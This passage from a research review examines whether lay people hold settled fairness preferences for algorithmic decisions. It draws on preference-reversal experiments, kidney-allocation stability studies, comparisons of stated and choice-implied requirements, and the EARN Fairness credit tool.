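Slovic also describes an experiment about public policy, which is closer to fairness. People chose between two road safety programmes, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. The researchers gave other people the same problem with one number missing and asked them to fill in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. From these answers, they inferred that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. People making a choice can pick the option that is better on the most important point,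 which is easy to justify, whereas filling in a number forces them to decide how much one thing is worth in terms of another.

Setting a tolerance for the gap between groups is like filling in the missing number, and choosing between two systems is like choosing a programme. A user might choose the system with the smaller gap regardless of how many bad loans it makes, but set a tolerance that allows a large gap when asked how many bad loans they would accept to narrow it by one point.

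### One settlement or two

Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992), in *Reversals of Preference in Allocation Decisions*, found that people cared more about equality when they rated settlements one at a time than when they compared them. Participants imagined a dispute with a neighbour over money from a vacant lot between their houses. One possible settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each of them $500. When participants saw the two side by side, 75% found the unequal settlement more acceptable, but 71% rated the equal one as more acceptable when they rated settlements one at a time.

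Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) argue in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* that some features are hard to judge without a comparison. People struggle to say whether $600 is a good settlement, but they can easily see that a neighbour is getting more. When they see two settlements side by side, it becomes obvious that one pays them $100 more than the other.

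They also report an experiment that is cleaner because every participant answered the same question about how much they would pay a computer programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in an obscure language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and averaged 4.9. People who saw both candidates offered $33,200 to the more experienced programmer and $31,200 to the one with better grades. People who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 to the more experienced programmer and $32,700 to the one with better grades.

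This explanation is partly an alternative to the constructed-preference view. The participants may have had settled opinions about the value of experience but not known whether 70 programs was a lot. If so, telling them the usual range should shrink the reversal without changing what they value.

People may state different fairness requirements depending on whether they see systems one at a time or in pairs. Suppose one lender approves 80% of good borrowers in both groups, and another approves 90% in group A and 85% in group B. The first lender looks fair and the second unfair when each is seen alone. But when people compare the two, they can see that the second is better for good borrowers in both groups, and some who would have demanded equality may prefer it. A researcher who shows one system at a time may therefore collect stricter requirements than one who shows pairs.

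### Whether rewording the question matters

Hannan, Chen and Joseph (2021), in *Who Gets What, According to Whom?*, varied both the decision and the wording in one experiment. They recruited 747 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. Each participant answered ten questions about which of two invented people should get a service. The invented people differed at random in eight features, such as age, occupation and criminal history. Each participant saw only one service, which was housing, tuition assistance, a life-saving covid treatment or device, or a device to relieve mild covid pain.

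Participants consistently favoured people with children and people without a record of violent crime. The effect of age depended on the service. Participants gave seventy-year-olds tuition assistance in only about 40% of the comparisons that included them, where 50% would mean age made no difference. They also favoured younger people for life-saving treatment, but older people for housing and pain relief.

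These shifts do not show that people lacked settled preferences. Someone with firm values could sensibly give tuition to a 20-year-old and pain relief to a 70-year-old, because these are different decisions. Haider, Clifton and Yin point out in *Do Crowdsourced Fairness Preferences Correlate with Risk Perceptions?* that choices between fairness measures also often depend heavily on the context. People who want different measures for lending and hiring may have a stable preference for each.

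Changing the wording of the question is a better test, since it should not affect someone whose mind is made up. Hannan and colleagues asked some participants who should get the service and others which outcome was "most fair". They also asked some participants to give the service to one person and others to take it away from one person. They tested these two changes on four services, and only three of the eight possible effects were statistically significant. All three involved tuition or pain relief, where the stakes were lower. For instance, participants who read the word "fair" were more likely to give tuition to nurses, janitors and people with children, and less likely to give it to bankers.

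This result counts against the idea that any change to a question produces a different answer. But every version showed two people side by side and required a choice. The experiment did not test a switch from choosing to pricing or rating, the kind of change that reversed preferences in the casino and in the neighbours' dispute. Rewording a question about fairness seems to have little effect on answers when the stakes are high, but changing the task could still affect them a great deal.

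In *Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a Wharton School project, Hsiao, Roth and colleagues describe an interactive tool for setting risk thresholds, the cutoffs at which a system changes its decision. People using it see how each setting trades one fairness measure against another. The researchers want to know which settings people consider fair, and whether the tool's design affects their answers. Wharton's Mack Institute lists the project as a funded research proposal, and the researchers do not appear to have published any results. A direct test of the design's effect would be to start the threshold at different positions for different people. If they adjust too little from the starting position, as people seem to when pricing bets, they will finish with different settings.

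### The same patients, again and again

Another way to test for settled preferences is to ask the same question repeatedly. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) did this with decisions about which of two patients should get a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared repeatedly. To stop participants recognising them, the researchers randomised which patient was on the left and the order in which the patients' features appeared.

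Three of the six pairs were meant to be uncontroversial. In one, the first patient would gain 20 years of life, could work 30 hours a week and had an elderly dependant, while the second would gain 10 years and could not work. Both had waited equally long. Nearly everyone chose the first patient. The other three pairs were meant to divide people. In one of these, the first patient would gain 10 years, had one elderly dependant and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years and could work twice as many hours, but had no dependants, had waited three years and was obese. The answers split 53% to 47%.

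The researchers measured how often each person's answer to a pair departed from the answer that person gave most often.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 19 | 52 |
| Features describing each patient | 4 | 5 |
| Appearances of each repeated pair per session | 1 | 2 |
| Changed answers, uncontroversial pairs | about 1% or less | 1% or less |
| Changed answers, controversial pairs | 10% | 12% to 14% |

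The Study 1 figure for controversial pairs covers only one pair, because more than 90% of answers to each of the other two favoured the same patient. People changed 5% to 6% of their answers to those two pairs. In Study 2, 47 of the 52 people changed their answer to at least one repeated pair.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with more people and eight features. It analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. On average, people changed between 6% and 20% of their answers, depending on the pair of patients. They changed least when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

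### Four reasons for a changed answer

People may change an answer because of random error, inattention, a real change of mind or the lack of any preference. Each of these causes should leave a different pattern in their answers.

| Explanation | Expected pattern in repeated answers |
|---|---|
| Random error | One usual answer with scattered exceptions, mostly in close cases |
| Inattention | Changes in easy cases too, and mostly in quick answers |
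| Change of mind | One answer up to some point, then the other |
| No preference | About half for each option, or answers that follow the format |

Inattention explains little of the instability in the smaller studies. Boerstler and colleagues discarded every session in which someone gave the kidney to a patient whose life it would shorten. In Study 2, stability was 92% among answers that took at least nine seconds and 93% among all answers. On the pair that split 53% to 47%, people averaged 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. Inattention may have mattered more in the larger study, where people changed about 6% of their answers even on the easiest pairs.

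Random error fits much of the rest. Suppose a person has fixed weights for every feature, which give one patient a total score d points higher than the other, but weighs the patients imprecisely. In the standard model that both groups of researchers used,

probability of choosing the higher-scoring patient = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

If d is 5, the person chooses the same patient 99% of the time, and if d is 1.8, they do so 86% of the time. A person with settled weights can therefore change their answer about 1% of the time in an easy case and 14% of the time in a close one, which is roughly what Boerstler and colleagues found.

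The researchers did find that people changed their answers more when each person's estimated scores for the two patients were closer. This check is partly circular, because the researchers estimated the weights behind those scores from all of a person's answers, including the unstable ones. Keswani and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating the weights only from pairs that were not repeated, and found the same relationship.

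Another result makes people look less consistent than they are. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session. In Study 2, models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, only slightly more than the 73% for models of different people. But when the researchers simulated participants who followed a fixed rule without error, the models from each participant's sessions agreed on only 89%. More than half of the apparent inconsistency could therefore come from fitting a model to 60 answers.

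A real change of mind is harder to detect, because the stability figure ignores the order of the answers. Someone who chose the first patient in five sessions and the second in the next five would score the same as someone who alternated. Better evidence comes from Keswani and colleagues, who trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones. Random error alone should make the model equally inaccurate in every later session, but for the 153 least stable people it became less accurate over time in three of four tests. Some of these people may have been changing their minds, although growing fatigue could also make later answers harder to predict.

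About half the participants, mostly the more stable ones, relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have grown tired, in which case an engineer should trust the early answers, or may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

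Some changes in preference may last only as long as the decision. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that such changes had disappeared a week after a decision in one experiment, and within 15 minutes in a second. They conclude that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand. But the preferences returned to their earlier level, which suggests that people had fairly stable preferences before the decision.

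Answers in Study 2 were too consistent for most people to have had no preference. Someone who tossed a coin each of the 20 times a pair appeared would depart from their more frequent answer about 41% of the time, compared with 12% to 14% in the study. That average could still hide a minority who answered at random among people who never wavered. But on the pair that split 53% to 47%, only about one person in seven chose their usual patient less than 70% of the time. Just over a quarter never changed their answer, and more than half were in between, leaning towards one patient without being sure.

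Someone whose answers split evenly may still have a preference. They may have considered both patients and found them equally deserving, or be torn between two settled priorities, as in Flanigan and Si's model. A single repeat is even harder to interpret. Any of the four explanations could fit the ten people who changed their ranking at the end of Luo and colleagues' credit study.

### What stable answers can rule out

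Swapping the patients and shuffling their features hardly changed people's answers to the easy pairs. This is strong evidence against the most extreme version of the view, that people have no preferences at all until they are asked, because it predicts that answers to every pair would change. But to choose a patient who is better on almost every feature, a person needs to know only that more years of life are better than fewer, not how many years are worth one dependant. A fairness requirement depends on trade-offs like that between years and dependants, and people wavered on those.

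Stable answers also do not show that people had a preference before the question. Everyone in the kidney studies did the same task each time, and people who construct a preference in the same way each time will reach the same answer. Nearly everyone who reversed in the casino did so in the predicted direction, so those reversals were not random either. To find out whether a requirement exists independently of the question, researchers would have to vary the task as well as repeat it, for example by asking the same applicants to set a tolerance one week and choose between systems the next. People may also waver more or less about a loan system than the kidney participants did, because those participants were lay people with nothing at stake and judged patients, not fairness measures.

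If the milder version of the view is right, no way of asking is neutral, and whoever designs the questions shares responsibility for the requirement. Slovic quotes a recommendation that designers of surveys about the value of the environment should work "not as archaeologists" but "as architects", helping people to build a position they can defend. For a loan system, this could mean showing applicants each option alone and beside its rivals, telling them the usual range of gaps, and asking them to reconcile conflicting answers. The resulting requirement would be easier to defend than a first answer, but the designer would have partly shaped it.

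## Whether what people say and what their choices imply really differ

Suppose a bank's applicants say they want counterfactual fairness, but when they compare pairs of systems, they keep preferring the one with equal approval rates. The bank has two requirements from the same people and must decide which to meet. All five views allow for such a gap between stated and implied preferences, but they predict different things about it.

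| Why users find it hard | What should happen when the same people state a rule and make comparisons |
|---|---|
| They misunderstand the measures | The gap shrinks as they understand the measures better |
| They can judge cases but not state the rule | Their comparisons follow a steady pattern, which their stated rules predict badly |
| They want things that conflict | They state several requirements, and their comparisons show only which one wins |
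| The options leave out what they mean | No listed measure fits either kind of answer well, and adding options changes both |
| They have no settled preference | Each way of asking produces its own answer, and neither is the true one |

Few studies of fairness have asked the same people both to state their views and to make choices. Most of the evidence comes from comparing one group's choices with another group's statements, so any difference could have several causes.

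### Inferring a measure from pairs of systems

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, looked for the fairness measure that best matches lay people's judgements. They asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk about software that predicts crime, and 100 about software that predicts skin cancer. The participants neither used such software nor were subject to its decisions.

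Each participant answered up to 20 questions. Each question showed ten invented people, with colours indicating their race and gender. It also showed what was true of each person, such as whether they reoffended, and what two algorithms had predicted. The participant chose the more discriminatory algorithm and explained why in a text box. The two algorithms were always equally accurate overall, so participants could not choose between them on that basis.

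The researchers considered four fairness measures: demographic parity, predictive parity, equal accuracy and equal miss rates. They calculated demographic parity and predictive parity for the high-risk label. Equal accuracy means that the algorithm has the same error rate for each group. In the crime scenario, equal miss rates mean that it wrongly labels as low risk the same share of each group's reoffenders.

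An answer to a hypothetical question can separate them. In one invented question, two of five women and two of five men reoffend, and each algorithm makes two mistakes.

| | Algorithm 1: women, men | Algorithm 2: women, men |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 1 of 5, 3 of 5 | 2 of 5, 2 of 5 |
| Mistakes | 1 of 5, 1 of 5 | 0 of 5, 2 of 5 |
| High-risk labels that are wrong | 0 of 1, 1 of 3 | 0 of 2, 1 of 2 |
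| Reoffenders missed | 1 of 2, 0 of 2 | 0 of 2, 1 of 2 |

Someone who cares about demographic parity should call Algorithm 1 more discriminatory, and someone who cares about equal accuracy should choose Algorithm 2. To allow for error, the researchers treated these as tendencies. They first scored how unequal each algorithm is on each measure:

inequality = 1/(2n) × sum over groups of [(group's rate / average rate)² − 1],

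where n is the number of groups. The score is 0 when all groups have the same rate. They then assumed that a person who follows a measure picks Algorithm 1 with probability

e^(I₁) / (e^(I₁) + e^(I₂)),

where I₁ and I₂ are the two algorithms' inequality scores on that measure. For demographic parity, the scores are 0.125 and 0, so the probability is 53%. For equal accuracy, they are 0 and 0.5, so it is 38%. On the other two measures the algorithms are equally unequal, which gives 50%.

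The software starts by treating the four measures as equally likely, at 25% each. If the participant picks Algorithm 1, the probability of demographic parity rises to 28% and that of equal accuracy falls to 20%, so one answer reveals little. In simulations, the researchers needed at least 600 of the 9,262 possible questions to identify the measure a person was following when the questions came in random order, but only about 20 when software chose each question based on the earlier answers.

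To choose a question, the software calculates how each possible answer would change the four probabilities. It then adds up their squares, which gives 0.25 when all four measures are equally likely and 1 when one is certain. It asks the question that should raise this total most on average. A question is useless if all four measures favor the same algorithm equally strongly.

### How often demographic parity fitted best

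The researchers matched a participant to a measure if its final probability was above 80%.

| Best-fitting measure | Crime risk | Skin cancer risk |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% |
| Equal accuracy | 0% | 3% |
| Predictive parity | 2% | 0% |
| Equal miss rates | 4% | 0% |
| No clear match | 14% | 24% |

The researchers had not expected this result. Before the experiment, they registered predictions that most people's answers would fit equal false-negative or false-positive rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer. Guessing doesn't explain the result, because simulated participants who answered at random seldom matched demographic parity. In the crime scenario, the share of participants who matched demographic parity was similar for men and women, and for liberals and conservatives.

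The participants' written reasons are the closest thing in the study to a stated preference. One person matched to demographic parity wrote that an algorithm "expected only black females to reoffend", which refers to the predictions and not to who actually reoffended. A person matched to equal accuracy wrote that an algorithm made more correct decisions for white people. Another participant, whom the software could not match to a rule, moved between miss rates and accuracy from one question to the next. These examples suggest that some people can state the rule their choices follow, but the researchers published only selected examples and did not count how often reasons and choices agreed.

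Some participants in the study *PreferenceNet* (2021) also gave reasons that were easy to turn into a formula. When asked why they had selected certain auctions as fair, they said they had added up how far each group's share was from 50% and chosen the auction with the smallest total. Others gave only vague reasons.

### Why lay people rejected the same measure in credit studies

In both *EARN Fairness* and the later study by Luo and colleagues, researchers explained fairness measures to lay people and asked them to choose among them for a credit system. Nobody in either study made demographic parity their first choice. This looks like a large gap between stated and implied preferences, but the studies also differed in several other ways.

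The simplest explanation is that the scenario matters, since people may want different things from a lender and a court. *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (2024) asked people in four countries to choose measures for three scenarios, including hiring. Only 30% of American participants chose the same measure every time, and the figure was highest in Japan, at 40%. But demographic parity did well in both scenarios that Srivastava and colleagues tested, even though one involved crime and the other cancer. Nobody seems to have used their method for loans.

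*How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2018) compared definitions of fairness between individual loan applicants. People tended to favour dividing the money in proportion to each applicant's merit. Demographic parity compares groups, so this result neither confirms nor contradicts a preference for it.

The studies also showed participants different information. Srivastava and colleagues described each person only by race, gender, true outcome and prediction, so a participant who thought a gap between groups acceptable if it reflected differences in their members' jobs could not check whether it did. Participants in the credit study could look through 20 features of each applicant.

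Information about the cause of an accuracy gap can change what people call fair. In Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, 85 people rated systems for detecting cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated three combined systems: 88% accurate for both races, 83% for both, or 88% for one and 78% for the other. They preferred equal accuracy when the separate models performed equally well or when they had no information about those models. When the separate models differed, they tended to rate the system that kept the difference as fairer, especially if the amounts of training data seemed to explain it. The researchers recruited partly through an engineering department and data science groups, so the result may not hold for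 lay people. It also concerns accuracy, not approval rates. But it shows how people could endorse equality when given a bare description and reject it when given more detail, without changing their values.

Both algorithms in the comparisons were also equally accurate, so the choices show which kind of equality people notice but not how much accuracy they would give up for it. In a separate survey, Srivastava and colleagues asked people to choose between accuracy and equality. One algorithm was 89% accurate for women and 99% for men, another was 86% accurate for both, and a third was in between. Participants gave accuracy more weight when a mistake could take away someone's life or freedom than when it could lead to a few days of flu or a bail payment.

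### The measures that were missing

The contrast probably has more to do with which fairness definitions each study included than with the scenario. Participants in the study by Luo and colleagues chose counterfactual fairness most often, but Srivastava and colleagues did not include it. The same person could prefer demographic parity to the other three definitions in the Srivastava study and prefer counterfactual fairness to all four. The two results would then be compatible and would not show a gap between what people say and what their choices imply.

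The original list also omitted equal false-positive rates, although the researchers' prediction about crime included them. A false positive here is a person who would not reoffend but is not labelled low risk. If low risk is the favourable label, equal false-positive rates are the same as equal opportunity. They were also central to ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS.

Srivastava and colleagues later ran a version with 50 participants that left out demographic parity and added this measure and one other. For crime, 32% of participants made choices that matched equal false-positive rates, 18% matched equal miss rates and 50% matched no measure. For cancer, 28% matched equal accuracy, 18% equal false-positive rates, 2% predictive parity and 52% no measure. The researchers take the large unmatched share as further evidence that people's choices follow demographic parity. This is reasonable,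 since people who followed another measure on the list should have matched it.

But the rerun also shows that a match can mean little. About half the participants matched some measure with a probability above 80%, even though most of them might have matched demographic parity if it had been an option. The 80% is the probability that a measure is the best of those listed, assuming that one of them is right, not the share of a person's answers that the measure predicts. Nobody has run a version that includes both demographic parity and the individual measures that were popular in the credit studies.

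### Whether understanding explains the contrast

Demographic parity is the easiest of the four measures to apply to a picture of ten people, because a participant only needs to count the high-risk labels in each group. People answering 20 such questions for five dollars may have counted labels because it was quick, in which case their choices don't reflect what they consider fair.

Srivastava and colleagues tested this with 20 participants, using menus that displayed each algorithm's figures on all four measures. In the crime scenario, 17 participants still matched demographic parity, which is good evidence against the shortcut. In the cancer scenario, only nine did. That is 45%, compared with 73% in the main experiment, although the researchers describe it as a majority. Calculating the measures for people may therefore have changed what they seemed to want in one of the two scenarios, though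 the sample is small.

The explanations in the credit study could have had the opposite effect. The software told participants about the strengths and limitations of every measure, so some may have avoided demographic parity because they had just read about its drawbacks. This would fit Saha and colleagues' finding that people who understood the rule better had a slight tendency to agree with it less. It would also mean that the participants' statements differed from the crowdworkers' choices because the participants were better informed, not because people say one thing and want another.

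The questions were also worded differently. Asking which algorithm is "more discriminatory" directs people's attention to how algorithms treat groups, while Luo and colleagues asked people how they would like to assess fairness for each feature. One of the crowdworkers noticed the problem with the wording and asked whether it is "discriminatory to predict correctly".

What people say and what their choices imply may still differ, but the contrast is poor evidence that they do. The two groups judged different decisions with different information, chose from different lists and answered different questions. To find out, researchers have to collect both statements and choices from the same people.

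### Food donors, drivers and charities who did both

Lee and colleagues did this for *WeBuildAI*, working for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers take surplus food from shops and canteens to places such as shelters and food pantries. Its staff chose a recipient for each donation by hand, and 20% of the recipients were getting 70% of the donations. The organisation wanted an algorithm that would recommend recipients. The participants included staff who would use the system, recipient organisations that would be subject to its decisions, donors and volunteer drivers.

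Each participant first made 40 to 50 pairwise comparisons. Each comparison described two possible recipients by features such as travel time, number of clients, local poverty and weeks since the last donation, and the participant chose which should get the food. The researchers used the answers to train a model that gave each feature a weight.

In a second session, participants wrote their own rules by assigning points to different values of each feature. They tried the rules on three to five comparisons and adjusted them. Thirteen people then chose to answer another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain the first model.

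Fifteen people completed all the sessions. Before choosing between their two models, 14 of them answered 50 new comparisons, which the researchers used to test both models. The researchers then showed each person graphs of the two models, labelled only X and Y, and went through every case where the models disagreed with each other or with the person's answer. Ten people said the trained model represented their beliefs better, and five chose the model they had written.

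Those who chose the trained model often did so because they had built it last, so it reflected their current thinking. Others thought it balanced the features more subtly than their own rules, which tended to change in steps. Four of the five who chose their written rules said the rules were better at including what mattered and leaving out what did not. For example, a trained model might give more and more weight to larger organisations when its owner did not want that.

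The remaining person rejected the trained model even though it predicted his answers to the new comparisons better than his written rules did (90% agreement versus 76%). He thought policy should be based on principles rather than decided case by case.

This is the best evidence that the two kinds of answer can differ in the same person, but it only weakly supports the idea that choices are the better guide. If all 15 people had chosen by tossing a coin, there would still have been about a 15% chance of ten or more picking the trained model. Many had also retrained that model after writing their rules, so it also reflected the thinking they had done while writing them. The accuracy test favoured the model too, because the test used the same kind of question as the training.

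The participants' accounts suggest that they paid attention to different things under each method. One volunteer sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones in her comparisons. When she had to write a rule, she decided that size should not matter, and then tried to apply this consistently in new comparisons. A staff member focused on travel time when comparing recipients, because the cases reminded her of daily operations, but her written rules put more weight on income and poverty. She eventually chose the trained model, saying that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

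The volunteer's story fits the view that people construct preferences as they answer, but it also shows that people can state a rule and use it to correct their own choices. The staff member seems to have had two real priorities, efficiency and equity, and to have needed both exercises to see how she wanted to balance them. However, participants were weighing features for handing out food, not choosing between measures of equality across groups, so the study doesn't show how much people's statements and choices would differ for a fairness requirement.

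### When the answer affects people's own pay

Participants in most of these studies had no personal stake in the outcome. In *Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical*, Peng, Naecker and colleagues (2020) proposed an experiment at Google to find out whether that matters. They planned to pay 1,000 crowdworkers to transcribe lines of handwriting for up to an hour, then have them choose between pairs of rules for dividing a bonus. A rule could reward the quantity of work, its quality or both.

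Half the workers would vote hypothetically, and half would know that one of their votes, picked at random, would take effect. Within each half, 250 people would see how each rule would change the range of payments, and 250 would see only the rule. The researchers would use the votes of people who saw only the rule to learn how hypothetical choices relate to real ones, then test whether the same relationship predicts real choices among people who also saw the payment information.

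The pay rules correspond fairly closely to fairness measures. Paying each group equally on average corresponds to demographic parity, and paying groups equally for the same work corresponds to equal opportunity. But all the workers would choose between described rules, so both kinds of vote are stated preferences. The experiment could show whether people state different rules when money is at stake, but not whether the rules they state differ from those their judgements of cases imply. The paper describes a design and a planned analysis but reports no results.

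### How large the gap is in other decisions

Psychologists have measured this gap for decisions that are not about fairness. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, asked people to imagine choosing a high school for their children. In their first study, 191 people made 14 choices among three schools described by seven features, then said how much weight they had put on each feature. The researchers also estimated the weights from the choices. The two sets of weights had an average correlation of 0.52. Across four studies, the average correlation ranged from 0.34 to 0.54, and the stated weights predicted a different choice from the estimated weights in 16% to 21% of decisions.

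When Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who followed their stated weights exactly, the correlation between stated weights and those estimated from choices was 0.79 rather than 1, because 14 choices give an imprecise estimate of a person's weights. Part of the apparent gap between what people say and what their choices imply therefore came from the method.

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found a smaller gap. Their participants made 100 choices, each between two homes or two films with nine features. The correlation between the weights a person reported and the weights that best fitted their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices reported the weights less accurately, which suggests that participants knew something about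 their own thinking that an observer could not infer from the choices.

These figures are not directly comparable, because Cash and Oppenheimer calculated correlations across people for each feature. Morris and colleagues point to another reason why earlier studies may have made people look ignorant of their own preferences. Those studies assumed that everyone weights all the features and adds them up, but only 40% of the participants in the new studies did so. The rest used shortcuts, such as considering only the most important feature. If a researcher fits a weighted sum to the choices of someone who used a shortcut, the fitted model will disagree with that person's report even when the report is accurate.

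Both teams asked people how they had made their choices, but a fairness requirement is about how a system should choose. The volunteer who decided that size should not matter could have described her earlier choices perfectly and still rejected them.

### An implied preference depends on the model

To infer a preference from someone's choices, a researcher has to assume a form for the rule that produced them. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) shows that different assumptions can produce different accounts of the same person.

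In their own model, people first simplify each feature, for instance by treating any number of dependants as "has dependants", and then combine the simplified features to reach a decision. How they simplify one feature can depend on another. The researchers compared this model with standard ones, using the kidney choices that Boerstler and colleagues had collected. The data covered 15 people from the first study and 40 from the second.

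| Model | Accuracy, first study | Accuracy, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% |
| Weighted sum (logistic) | 90% | 89% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% |

The two-stage model and the weighted sum are about equally accurate, but they can describe the same person quite differently. According to both, one participant in the first study cared mainly about dependants and alcohol, and hardly at all about past crimes. But in the two-stage model, going from no dependants to one mattered far more than going from one to two, and the years of life a patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no dependants. A weighted sum cannot express either pattern, because it gives every extra dependant the same value. The two models' accuracy for this person was 78% and 76%, too close to show which description was right.

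The researchers tested the method on a simulated decision-maker whose rules they knew. This decision-maker gave one point to the patient with more years to gain, one to any patient with dependants and one to any patient who had waited more than six years, with some random error. The two-stage model recovered the thresholds and predicted 76% of the choices. A weighted sum predicted 74%, but its weights did not reveal the thresholds.

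A wrong model can therefore create a gap between words and choices. Suppose this decision-maker correctly says, "It matters whether a patient has dependants, but not how many." A researcher who fits a weighted sum to the choices will find that every extra dependant counts in a patient's favour, and may conclude that people don't know their own rule. A system built on that sum will favour a patient with three dependants over an otherwise identical patient with one, which the decision-maker never wanted.

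The two-stage model may not describe how people actually think. Cousins and colleagues based it on research about decision-making but have not yet tested whether people think its descriptions match their reasoning. Its accuracy also shows only that it fits people's choices as well as competing models do.

Fairness measures raise the same problem. *On Learning and Enforcing Latent Assessment Models using Binary Feedback* (2022) fitted several measures to crowdworkers' judgements of short descriptions of defendants. In one analysis, more people's judgements satisfied demographic parity than calibration or equal opportunity. In another analysis, of 249 people, calibration fitted better than demographic parity, and the judgements of more than 60% of people fitted none of the group measures.

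Choosing questions adaptively makes the assumptions matter more, because the software uses them to decide what to ask as well as how to read the answers. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested adaptive questions on simulated people. Adaptive questions were more efficient than random ones when preferences were stable and had roughly the form that the software assumed. They were about as good as random ones when the assumed form was badly wrong, and no better and sometimes worse when preferences changed drastically and there were many features. The 20 questions that Srivastava and colleagues used are therefore enough for someone who follows one of the four measures throughout, but may not be enough for someone who follows two or changes their mind halfway.

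### What a decisive study would need

To settle the matter, researchers would have to ask the same people to state a requirement and to compare pairs of systems for the same decision, and then repeat both tasks. For instance, they could show several hundred loan applicants the same records and the same list of measures, including counterfactual fairness. Half would state their requirement first and half would compare first, because in *WeBuildAI* the method that people used last seems to have had an advantage. Applicants would also need the options "undecided" and "neither is acceptable", or the comparisons would hide conflicts and missing options.

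The repeat shows how much disagreement to expect from wavering alone. If people's statements have a correlation of 0.8 from one week to the next, and the preferences implied by their choices have a correlation of 0.7, then even people with no gap at all would show a correlation between the two of only about

√(0.8 × 0.7) = 0.75.

Only a correlation clearly below this would be evidence of a gap. The researchers would also have to find the gap with several models of choice, to show that it did not depend on one assumption about how people combine features.

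Finally, participants should see where their statements and choices conflict and say which they would keep. Liscio (2024) reports in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* that addressing conflicts between people's choices and the reasons they give improves estimates of what they value. For a loan system, the corrections would also help to distinguish the five views. People who can judge cases but not state rules would probably rewrite their rule to fit their choices in most cases. People who had misread a measure would probably change their statement once they saw what the measure does. People who tend to keep whichever answer they gave last probably had no settled preference for either method to find.

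## Whether explanation and discussion change what people ask for

If people state poor requirements mainly because they misunderstand the fairness measures, explaining the measures should often change what they ask for, and their new answers should be clear and stable. For example, a loan applicant might ask for predictive parity, see a demonstration of what it does, and ask for equal opportunity instead. Explanation should help less if the difficulty has another cause. People who want conflicting things will see the conflict more clearly but still be unable to resolve it. People whose idea of fairness is not among the measures offered will be better able to say what is missing. People with no settled preference may change their answer after any explanation, good or bad.

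To find out what an explanation changed, researchers need to know what people would have asked for without it. *EARN Fairness* and the interviews by Cheng and colleagues give the most detail about what people want after getting help. But in both studies, the researchers explained the measures before asking anyone to choose, and there was no comparison group, so the results can't show how much the help changed people's choices.

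### A tool that shows each measure at work

*EARN Fairness* recruited 18 potential decision subjects without AI training, aged 18 to 47, for a credit scenario based on the German records. Each person first spent an hour with a researcher, exploring a software tool and thinking aloud. They chose their top three of eight measures and set tolerances.

The tool lists the applicants, with each one's true credit rating and the model's prediction. It defines every measure in plain words and illustrates the two measures of individual fairness, counterfactual fairness and consistency, with pie charts. For the others, it shows a bar for each group and a third bar for the difference. For example, someone who selects age and predictive equality sees the share of under-25s with bad credit whom the model wrongly approved, the same share for older applicants, and the gap. Another click shows a picture for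 each applicant, green for good credit and red for bad, sorted into boxes by group and prediction. The tool then shows the formula using the boxes and the number of people in each, so the user can see whom the measure counts and out of what total.

Users set a tolerance by dragging a slider that widens a green "fairness zone", and measures inside the zone turn green. They can also change a prediction and watch the group measures update.

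| Measure | First choices |
|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | 7 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 6 |
| Consistency | 5 |
| Equal opportunity | 1 |
| Equalized odds | 1 |
| Demographic parity, predictive equality or predictive parity | 0 |

The choices add up to 20 because two people ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency equal first. The order of the top three means little with so few people. Even in a random sample, seven out of 18 would be consistent with support from about 20% to 60% of the population. When Luo and colleagues later used the same records and the same eight measures, counterfactual fairness came first and conditional statistical parity was well behind.

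Nobody put demographic parity first, and the participants' reasons help explain why. Five objected that it ignores whether applicants are qualified, and one of them said it "doesn't actually care about real good or bad". This is accurate, so these five seem to have understood the measure before rejecting it. Their objection is the study's best evidence that explanation can lead to an informed answer, although they might have rejected demographic parity without the tool.

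Other participants needed more explanation than the tool gave. Eight participants found the tool mentally demanding, and six wanted to know what the measures would mean in practice. One said, "I can understand how they are calculated but don't know what the point is." The tool showed which applicants a measure counts, but not what would happen to applicants if a bank had to satisfy it. The researchers did not test comprehension, so we don't know how many choices were based on a misunderstanding.

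Participants' tolerances varied more than their choices of measure. On average, they accepted a gap of 9.28% between groups, but individual answers ranged from 0% to 30%. For subgroups, which combine features (such as young women), the average was 13%. For the two individual measures, the minimum score participants wanted averaged 92.44%, where 100% is perfectly fair.

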